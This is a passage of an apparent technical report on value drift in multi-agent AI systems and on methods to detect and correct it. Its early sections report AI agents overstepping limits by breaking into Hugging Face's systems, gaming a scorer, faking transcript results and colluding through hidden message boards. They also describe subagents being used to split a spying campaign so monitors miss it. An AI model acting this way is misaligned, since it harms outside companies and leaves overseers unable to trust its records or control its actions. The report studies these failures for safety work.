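Agents can also serve a goal that none of them would accept if they saw all of it. Anderson describes how a hacking group, GTG-1002, used Claude for a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate Claude subagent. No subagent saw enough to object, so the subagents' values did not need to change. Anthropic's monitoring failed for the same reason. The hackers chose the goal in this case, but an orchestrator whose values had drifted could impose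 a harmful goal in the same way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

The agents had started communicating two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a missing file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that agents with different models and different tasks used this message board. In early July their activity crashed the store, and rebuilding it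 erased the board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages there.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to read the agents' messages and private reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the second board up to 13 July and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the peak on 11 July quickly took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

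The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject these answers. They hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face. But the version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

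The instructions stayed the same throughout, and the agents remembered them. Unlike the agents in the compaction tests, which broke rules that a summary had dropped, these agents discussed the rule at length and then worked around it. Their idea of what they were working for changed. One observed that its task had been an exploit challenge and it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test to get information for the others. One of these had a very large budget left and hesitated, but gave in after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself.

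This may not be value drift during use, although it looks like it. Several of the agents that took such risks believed they had little to lose because they expected the scorer to fail them anyway. An agent that helps others once its own task seems hopeless may have had that priority from the start.

### Peers, training and missing safeguards

During the incident, one agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent stopped because it thought it had no right to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It resumed after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation even though the peer had no authority to give it.

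Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
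| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all the agents expected to learn something useful for cheating on the test, and far fewer mentioned helping others or taking orders. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent may follow its peers without writing that it is doing so. Still, the table suggests that the board attracted agents mainly by offering something they already wanted.

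The agents on the board were also far from typical. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

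The 90% participation rate therefore describes agents that were mostly stuck and already looking for a way round the rules. It does not measure susceptibility as the earlier experiments did, where researchers chose which agents would read a disturbed message. Some agents resisted. One read the board, called the activity clearly unethical and left. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely limited what agents did, and that none tried to alert a human.

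The clearest evidence of drift comes from training records. For its technical report on the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. So did attempts to probe systems outside the task, some of which had earned rewards. One agent, asked to recreate a program it could not see, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI did not set out to produce this change, as researchers in most training experiments do, and measured it only afterwards.

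OpenAI believes the improvised communication grew out of training in which agents had a proper collaboration tool and benefited from using it. CyberScoop quotes the report's statement that the research model was trained "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". Anderson adds that OpenAI thinks training agents to act as subagents under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to each other. This is plausible, since a good subagent does what another agent tells it to do. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a model that lacked this training, and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate this. Anderson also notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic may use similar training, or agents may learn to cooperate in some more general way.

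The models became more persistent and cooperative, but the safeguards around them did not keep up. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring, while OpenAI says only that the monitors "did not run" on these evaluations. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had also removed the filters that block dangerous requests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would attack anyone in an ordinary product.

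In a later test, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the light prompt used for research and then with the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products. With the commercial setup, the tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100. Among these incidents, this is the most striking example of how much the prompt and software can change an agent's behavior while the model stays the same. An insurer that moved its AI assessor to a new software framework would have good reason to repeat every safety test.

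OpenAI calls the experiments behind the hundredfold reduction preliminary, and "could fall" describes a favourable result, not an average. The prompt and the software changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The reduction may also be less reassuring in a large group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if 7 had attacked instead of 700, one of them could still have posted its methods for the rest. But much of the attack depended on many agents dividing up the work, so 7 might have achieved nothing.

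OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but an attack whose details are already known is easier to detect than a new kind of attack.

### Agents that tamper with their own records

In the claims system, the monitor changed least, and the danger was that the other components would drift away from it. An agent can also interfere with the records that a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the researchers found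 faked results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

These agents were trying to pass a test and treated the scorer as another obstacle. An agent can therefore damage oversight without aiming to escape it. An assessor told to clear a backlog by Friday might raise the monitor's threshold because the monitor was holding up a third of its claims. The insurer's reports would then show a smaller backlog and fewer alarms, both of which would look like improvements. The weakened monitor would also make the incident harder to find.

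### Rates, causes and cases nobody noticed

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many similar systems ran without trouble. The 700 attackers came from tens of thousands of agents, but that ratio is the rate for a test with impossible tasks, very large budgets and few safeguards. No comparable count exists for companies that changed a prompt or a model and noticed nothing wrong.

The causes of these incidents are hard to separate because several were usually present at once. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The missing safeguards were a fourth condition. Each condition can be present or absent, so researchers would need to compare up to 16 combinations to find out what each contributed. The incident shows what happened under one combination, and the test with the commercial prompt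 and software covers part of another. The effects of the April update to GPT-4o are hard to separate for the same reason, because one release included several changes and a single rollback reversed them all.

The records can mislead investigators. The faked results that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests by about 7% of the agents, but they could have missed subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying and that they could not rule out deception. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the training runs, the safeguards and the company's response, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those subjects.

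Even serious failures can go unrecognised for weeks. One OpenAI team saw agents using the first message board in late May. A security alert on 27 June led other staff to it, but they decided the tests could continue. The leaders who handled the crash in July did not understand its significance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

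Outsiders have found other cases. In September 2026, Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers went on to find more sites where agents had gathered. These agents left messages on public pages, but most value drift would leave no such trace. If the insurer's assessor became slightly stricter each month, nothing would crash, and each refused customer would see only their own refusal letter.

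## Tests of methods for detecting drift and locating its source

If an assessor becomes slightly stricter each month, the insurer will notice only if it looks for the change. It could test each component on its own or examine the letters and payments the system sends out, but either check alone would miss some failures.

Testing the parts separately misses failures that arise from their interactions. Reid and colleagues note that interactions between agents increasingly shape how multi-agent systems behave. In the off-switch game, the advertising agents each passed an individual test but together overrode their manager.

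Checking only the final output misses jobs that look finished but aren't. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers, and judged success by the final state of the company's database rather than by the conversation. Many agents stopped too early but reported no error and ended politely. A Mistral model that read the transcripts labelled 99% of them failures. Its stated probabilities ranked a failed run above a successful one only 43% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

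A score based on the agents' internal activity measured how far each run departed from successful ones. It ranked the pair correctly 79% of the time, but only 62% when Naagarajan and Streif left out runs with tool errors. Computing the score also requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer that rents its models doesn't have.

### Repeating the same questions

A probe set needs only answers. Suppose the insurer writes 400 test claims that it ought to pay and gives them to the assessor before and after an update. The old version wrongly refuses 8 of them (2%) and the new version 20 (5%). With an average rate of 3.5%, the difference has a z-score of

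$$z = \frac{0.05 - 0.02}{\sqrt{0.035 \times 0.965 \times \left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{400}\right)}} \approx 2.3$$

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of a change, but 400 claims are barely enough. If the true rates were 2% and 5%, a test with 400 claims would fall short of the conventional cut-off of 1.96 more than a third of the time. Reducing that risk to 20% would take about 590 claims.

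Detecting rarer failures requires far larger sets of claims. If the rate rose from 0.2% to 0.5%, the insurer would need about 4,100 claims in each round to expect the same z-score. The insurer can save effort by testing mainly borderline claims, where a change in priorities is most likely to alter the decision, but the result then no longer estimates the failure rate among ordinary customers.

The formula treats the two rounds as separate samples, but both rounds use the same claims, so the result depends on which decisions changed. If the new version's 20 refusals include the original 8, then 12 decisions went from "pay" to "refuse" and none went the other way. A test for paired data gives a z-score of about 3.5 in this case. If the new version instead paid the original 8 and refused 20 others, the z-score would be 2.3. A model's decisions also vary from run to run, so the insurer should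 run the old version twice on the same claims to see how many decisions change by chance.

The method needs a separate probe set for the whole system, with test claims that pass through every component. If the whole system's results change while each component's stay the same, the cause probably lies in how the components interact or in something nobody tested, such as the shared memory. Testing five components and the whole system makes six comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Allowing for this raises the cut-off to about 2.6, and the assessor's result of 2.3 would no longer exceed it.

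The insurer must also choose what to compare each result with. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated agents that learned from each other and found that a fixed baseline raised alarms about legitimate learning. A baseline that moved with recent behaviour avoided those alarms but also adjusted to an agent that slowly turned harmful. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Comparing the claims system's results with last month's would show sudden changes, while comparing them with those of the version the insurer originally approved would show slow ones.

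### Mapping the answers of black-box agents

Counting wrong refusals can detect only a change that someone has already thought to look for. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) introduces a more open-ended method, the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space. It uses only the agents' answers, while the Agent Stability Index also requires records of tool use and human interventions.

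Every agent answers the same questions several times on each date. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Averaging the repeated answers gives a table $\bar{X}_n^{(t)}$ for agent $n$ on date $t$, with one row per question. The distance between two tables is

$$D = \left\lVert \bar{X}_n^{(t)} - \bar{X}_{n'}^{(t')} \right\rVert_F$$

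which means subtracting them entry by entry, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If there were one question and the assessor's average answer moved from (3, 1) to (0, 5), the distance would be $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

The method calculates this distance for every pair of agents and dates. It places each agent on each date as a point $\psi_n^{(t)}$ on a map with a few dimensions, keeping the distances on the map as close as possible to the calculated ones. For example, the assessor in January and the assessor in June are two points on the same map.

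To test one agent, Bridgeford and Helm measure the distance between its points at two dates, $\lVert \psi_n^{(t)} - \psi_n^{(t')} \rVert$. They then pool its answers from both dates, split them at random into two groups and measure the distance again, repeating this many times. If 1% of the random splits produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

For a group of agents, such as all the insurer's customer-facing agents, they compare two clouds of points, $X$ from the first date and $Y$ from the second, using the energy distance:

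$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert$$

The energy distance is twice the average distance between points from different dates, minus the average distance between points from the first date and the average distance between points from the second. It is zero when the points from the two dates have the same distribution. Here the random comparison swaps the two dates for about half of the agents.

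In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the single-agent test had a rate of 5% to 10%, and the group test stayed close to 5%. With only five agents, the single-agent test detected a small change nearly four times as often as a general-purpose alternative.

Bridgeford and Helm also tested the method on change they had not introduced themselves. They built 99 agents from one small Mistral model, each playing a member of the US Congress and drawing on that member's tweets. At each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, every agent answered 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics and 100 on candy and chocolate, using only the tweets posted up to then. COVID-19 should have changed the answers on health, while the candy questions would reveal any general change in how the agents wrote.

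The researchers ranked the intervals between dates by how far the agents moved and compared that ranking with how close each interval was to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. The correlation was 0.51 for public health (p = 0.014), 0.34 for general politics (p = 0.11) and 0.01 for candy (p = 0.956). The four sharpest changes in the health answers all fell within those two years.

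The control questions made this result convincing, because the agents changed on all three topics to some degree. The insurer could do the same by asking its agents about doubtful claims and, as a control, about a topic such as office opening hours. If both sets of answers changed, a new writing style would be a likely explanation.

The method can't identify which component caused a change. Bridgeford and Helm knew that new tweets were responsible because they had kept the model fixed. Distance on the map doesn't measure harm either. A friendlier tone might move an agent much further than a slight reluctance to pay would. The test assumes that questions are asked separately, so it doesn't cover behaviour that develops during a conversation. Each topic also required 247,500 answers per date, which took about three hours on one high-end graphics processor.

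### Finding the responsible agent in the logs

After a failure, engineers can read the logs to find which agent was responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this for them. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If the assessor misreads a policy and the customer-facing agent repeats the mistake in a letter, the decisive error is the assessor's misreading.

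The best method for naming the agent gave GPT-4o the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step showed it the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the original task and tests in which it wasn't.

Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, improved on this by having a model first turn the log into a diagram. Each node records what an agent received and produced, and each link marks where a later agent reused something that contributed to the failure. A second agent starts from a suspicious node and works backwards, checking each link against the log. The table gives accuracy when the model does not know the correct answer to the original task:

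| Method | Automatically built systems: agent | Step | Hand-built system: agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Opus 5, diagram | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement in finding the right step came from using the newer model rather than the diagram. The step is still harder to find in logs from the hand-built system, which more closely resembles a commercial product. Even with the diagram, Opus 5 found the right step in only 17 of that system's 58 logs.

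High scores on other collections of failures can be weak evidence that a method works. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif used, a rule that always named the last step as the error, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of their agents failed by giving up, and by convention the error was labelled at the point where they gave up. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive error that the researchers could confirm by replaying the run, and on those the rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule. By that standard, several published systems still had a clear advantage on other data.

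Test results can also depend on how researchers obtain the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger collection called Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the inserted errors may not resemble those that agents make on their own. In another collection, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier matched GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on inserted errors, while GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones.

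Slow drift is a harder problem because there may be no decisive error to find. If the assessor has become slightly stricter, each refusal in its log may be defensible, and only the number of refusals has changed. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were more useful in aggregate than for individual failures. All three methods they tried correctly identified the agent most often responsible for the hand-built system's failures. An insurer could therefore compare how often each component is blamed before and after an update, even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

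These methods all depend on logs that show what the agents did and why. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, research for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Swapping versions in every combination

A version swap test doesn't rely on anyone's reading of a log. Suppose the insurer updates its orchestrator, assessor and customer-facing agent in the same month, and wrongful refusals on its probe set rise from 2% to 11%. With an old and a new version of each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible systems. These results are invented:

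| Orchestrator | Assessor | Customer-facing agent | Valid claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 2% |
| New | Old | Old | 10% |
| Old | New | Old | 10% |
| Old | Old | New | 3% |
| New | New | Old | 10% |
| New | Old | New | 11% |
| Old | New | New | 11% |
| New | New | New | 11% |

An engineer who starts with the new system and restores one component at a time sees only the last four rows. Restoring the orchestrator or the assessor does not change the rate, and restoring the customer-facing agent lowers it to 10%. The engineer would attribute 1 point to the customer-facing agent and have no explanation for the other 8.

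Either the new orchestrator or the new assessor is enough on its own to cause the whole 8-point rise. The new orchestrator might tell the assessor to refuse incomplete claims, while the new assessor might refuse them even without that instruction. Restoring the old versions of both brings the rate down to 3%.

The reverse can also happen when a fault appears only if both new versions are present. Restoring the old version of either component then removes all 8 points, so each component looks fully responsible. If the engineer instead started with the old system and updated each component separately, neither update would seem harmful.

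Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a way to divide the blame. They average the effect of updating a component over every order in which the engineer could make the updates:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{3!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(\text{earlier updates and } i) - v(\text{earlier updates}) \right]$$

where $v$ is the refusal rate with those updates installed. The orchestrator comes before the assessor in three of the six orders and adds 8 points each time. In the other three it adds nothing, so its share is (3 × 8 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 4 points. The assessor's share is also 4 and the customer-facing agent's is 1, which together make up the full rise of 9.

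*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applied this approach to systems in which the mechanisms producing the data change. Banks face the same problem when a forecast changes after they revise several inputs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that replacing the inputs one after another in a single order always accounts for the full difference, but the share attributed to each input can depend on the order.

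An engineer should still keep the whole table, because the shares alone don't show how many components need to be restored. If the 8-point fault occurred only when both new versions were present, the shares would again be 4, 4 and 1, but restoring either one would repair it. In the table above, the engineer has to restore both.

Such interactions occur in practice. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent and found 183 cases where an addition helped more when others were already present, so choosing additions one at a time was unreliable. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), some repairs to a modular financial system worked only in combination. That paper treats a swap that improves the result as evidence of a fault. It labels a swap that changes nothing "unresolved", because a later component may be ignoring its input and hiding the repair.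 Measuring susceptibility could reveal such a component.

Running all eight systems on 400 claims takes 3,200 runs. With five updated components the number would be 12,800, and with ten it would exceed 400,000. *DAAF* (2026) reduces the number of runs by sampling some of the possible orders, then training a model to predict the effects of later edits. Small effects would remain uncertain even with all 3,200 runs, and the insurer could not distinguish the customer-facing agent's 1-point effect from chance.

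### When the yardstick moves

Naagarajan and Streif could check each run definitively against a database, but assessing the tone or fairness of a letter requires judgment, and companies often use a language model for this. If the supplier updates that model, the scores can change even when the system being tested has not.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Because the proposals never changed, neither did their quality. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change in a judge:

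| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point: scores shift up or down together | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the scores |
| The order: some proposals overtake others | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| The resolution: the judge stops telling proposals apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

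An average would have hidden the change in Gemma, because its shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Mistral still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal before giving nearly all of them the same score, so reading its explanations would not have exposed the failure.

Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when a new version replaced the old one. Much of this was noise, because the top 30% also changed when the same version scored the proposals twice. The update itself added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

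Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judge before anyone relies on a new version. The audit checks whether the scores have bunched together, then whether their order has changed, and finally whether only the starting point has moved. They chose the exact cut-offs after seeing some of their data, but the audit also gave a sensible diagnosis when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge. Adjusting the scores then reduced disagreement about which proposals passed, from 33% to 19%.

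Freezing the judge avoids this problem. The insurer would have to run an open model itself, since a supplier can retire a hosted one. But a frozen judge, like an unchanged monitor, can become outdated. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that the judge's agreement with human assessments can decline as customers, policies and cases change. Freezing the judge also does not remove errors it shares with the agents it assesses.

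Another remedy is to have the current judge regularly rescore a set of anchors, which are old cases with fixed human scores. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) argues that a change in the insurer's system can't affect old letters, so if the judge's scores for them shift, the judge has changed.

Checking the anchors continually creates a statistical problem. Li applied an ordinary z-test after every new score, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. It starts with a stake of 1, and after $n$ anchor scores the stake is

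$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\right]$$

where $g_i$ is the gap between the judge's score and the human's, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $q_0$ is the average gap at the start, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, set from earlier scores. This version looks for a harsher judge, and another with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient one. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone looks. With five scoring criteria and two directions, an alarm at 100 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to 10%.

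Li tested this by switching judges partway through a stream of scored answers, so the change was a real model update at a known moment. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth answer, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. On a second dataset, it detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth answer, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

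With too few anchors, the method can identify the wrong source of a change, which can be worse than missing the change. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the method with the smaller anchor set attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, although only the judge had changed. Engineers who acted on that result would have rolled back a product that was working properly. If the system and the judge both change, the method is designed to report only the judge, so the insurer would have to test the system again after repairing or replacing the judge.

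The full setup used a cheap judge to score every answer and an expensive judge to score the anchors and a sample of the answers. It cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real declines in the system.

Those figures exclude human labeling, which would take one person 50 hours for 200 anchor cases at 15 minutes each. The labels can also go out of date. If the insurer changed its definition of storm damage, a judge that correctly applied the new definition would disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted, so someone would have to relabel the affected cases.

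## Tests of methods for keeping parts on a common goal through updates

Once the insurer has found the update that changed its system, it can go back to the earlier version, but only until the supplier retires that version. Every component eventually has to change. Some remedies act within one model or one team, such as holding a model's routing in place during fine-tuning or naming a safety lead. The approaches below apply to a whole system whose parts keep changing. Researchers tested them by making the changes or planting the faults themselves, and none of the tests followed a system through its suppliers' own updates.

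### Training the parts together

Preference training usually shows a model two answers to the same request and makes the one people preferred more likely. Wang and colleagues wanted to train a language model and an image generator this way as a pair, but met two obstacles. First, the models exchange text, so the usual method of tracing an error back to the weights that caused it doesn't work across the two models. Second, people judge only the finished pictures. They can't rank sets of captions separately, because a caption's value depends on how the image generator will draw it.

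Their method, SysDPO, starts by drawing the system as a graph, with an arrow wherever one component reads another's output. If the language model turns a request $x$ into captions $y$, and the image generator turns each caption $y_i$ into a picture $z_i$, the probability of a complete run is

$$p(y, z \mid x) = p_{\text{language}}(y \mid x)\prod_i p_{\text{image}}(z_i \mid y_i)$$

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one part for each component. SysDPO then compares a preferred run of the whole system with a rejected one. For component $k$, let $g_k$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of its output in the preferred run, minus the same figure for the rejected run. Training minimises

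$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\sum_k g_k}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls whenever the sum rises, so every component learns from a judgement that people made only about the final result.

Wang and colleagues asked for series of three pictures in which some quality, such as brightness or coldness, increased from one picture to the next. An automatic scorer checked the order:

| Training | Series in the right order |
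|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| None, but keeping the best of four attempts | 67% |
| Both together | 73% |

Joint training did best, though picking from four attempts came close without any training. The same scorer had ranked the training examples, so the trained models may have partly learned its quirks.

In a second test, one small Qwen model answered a question and another revised the answer. An automated judge preferred the trained pair's answers to the untrained pair's 66% of the time when the models were trained jointly and 57% when they were trained separately. Training only the second model, but on preferences about the whole system's answers, gave 64%. What the preferences are about therefore seems to matter more than how many models are trained on them, although with 193 test questions these differences could partly be chance.

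SysDPO needs access to every component's weights, so an insurer that rents its models can't use it. The method also assumes a fixed graph, whereas an orchestrator may choose subagents during a job. Joint training fits the components to each other's current versions, and Wang and colleagues did not replace a component afterwards. If the assessor has learned to write notes that suit the current orchestrator, a later orchestrator may misinterpret them.

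### Rewards that go out of date

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, give each component its own score instead. A separate language model learns a local reward $r_k$, which predicts how much component $k$'s output will help the final result. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$ that the component might produce, the local reward should satisfy

$$r_k(a) \ge r_k(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid a] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid b]$$

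where $R$ is the score of the whole system's result, averaged over what the later components might do.

To train the assessor's reward, the insurer would run a claim as far as the assessor and collect two different assessments from it. The rest of the system would finish processing the claim several times from each assessment, and the insurer would record which one led to better results. It could then improve each component in whichever way suits that component, by retraining a model, rewriting a prompt or choosing another model, so the method also works with rented models.

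These rewards become unreliable when another component changes. Suppose the customer-facing agent writes good letters only from long notes, so the assessor's reward favours length. After an upgrade, the agent writes better letters from short notes. The reward still favours length, so using it to improve the assessor now makes the letters worse. Changing the assessor also makes rewards further down the chain less reliable, because its new notes are unlike any they have scored. OPTIMAS therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons after each change and refits the rewards. It keeps a change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test cases.

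OPTIMAS improved all five systems that Wu and colleagues tested, including ones for product recommendation, medical questions and coding. They report an average gain of 11.92% over the best rival method, but on the coding task the unmodified system beat every rival. Against the strongest alternative in each case, counting the unmodified system, the average gain is about 10.6%.

The output with the higher local reward led to the better final result 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to judge the outputs directly, was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A reviewer who reads one component's output may therefore be unable to tell whether it helps the system.

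Wu and colleagues prove only that their method, OPTIMAS, reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. In the invented version-swap results, the main fault disappeared only when the insurer restored both the old orchestrator and the old assessor. OPTIMAS would test each repair separately and reject both, because neither helps alone.

Components fitted to a common score also share its omissions. On one question-answering task, the local reward learned to prefer short answers because the official measure penalised extra words. If the insurer's score counted speed and cost but not wrongful refusals, refitting the rewards would keep the components consistent with one another while they refused more valid claims.

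### Checking an update before it goes live

Later tests supported the warning by Sculley and colleagues that improving a part can worsen the whole. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures (2016)* describes tests on an image-captioning system whose three components recognised what was in a picture, wrote possible captions and ranked them. People corrected one component's output by hand, and the researchers fed the correction back into the system to see how the final caption changed. Errors spread irregularly, so a better output from one component did not guarantee a better caption.

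Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, found a similar problem when the other part is a person. Suppose an AI assessor gets 10 claims in 100 wrong, all about floods, and an employee has learned to check every flood claim, so no errors reach customers. An update then reduces the errors to 6, all about theft. The employee still checks only the flood claims, so all 6 errors get through. On data from three high-stakes fields, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalizing the new version during training for errors that the old version did not make, although this reduces accuracy somewhat.

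Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, turn compatibility into a set of checks that every new version must pass. The examples here are invented:

| Check | Question | How a new assessor could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the other components still use it? | It writes the payout in words where the orchestrator expects a number |
| Policy | Do the existing rules cover everything it can do? | It can now contact repair firms, which no rule mentions |
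| Behaviour | Does it act as the rest of the system expects? | It decides more claims correctly but asks for documents three times as often |
| Recovery | Can the system undo its failures? | It overwrites notes that the old version would need |

A new version first undergoes these checks and runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with artificial disturbances. It then runs in shadow, receiving the same live inputs as the current version, but its decisions have no effect. If it passes, it replaces the current version under monitoring, and the old version stays available so that it can be restored.

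Qin and colleagues tested the process on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They ran six rounds of updates and repeated the experiment 15 times. The table gives results for the final round:

| | No updates | Every update installed | Only checked updates installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated updates that proved unsafe | 0% | 60% | 0% |
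| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The paper concludes that checking preserved most of the benefit of updating, but its figures show that checking kept about a quarter of it (1.9 of 7.4 percentage points). The difference in completed tasks between checked and unchecked updating could be due to chance. The gain in safety from checking is much clearer.

The first round of checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty updates and accepted all 18 good ones. Shadow running accounted for 40% of the problems that it and the sandbox found. When Qin and colleagues disturbed a live update, rolling back to the old version worked in about 80% of attempts, so an insurer that relies on rollback needs another plan for when it fails.

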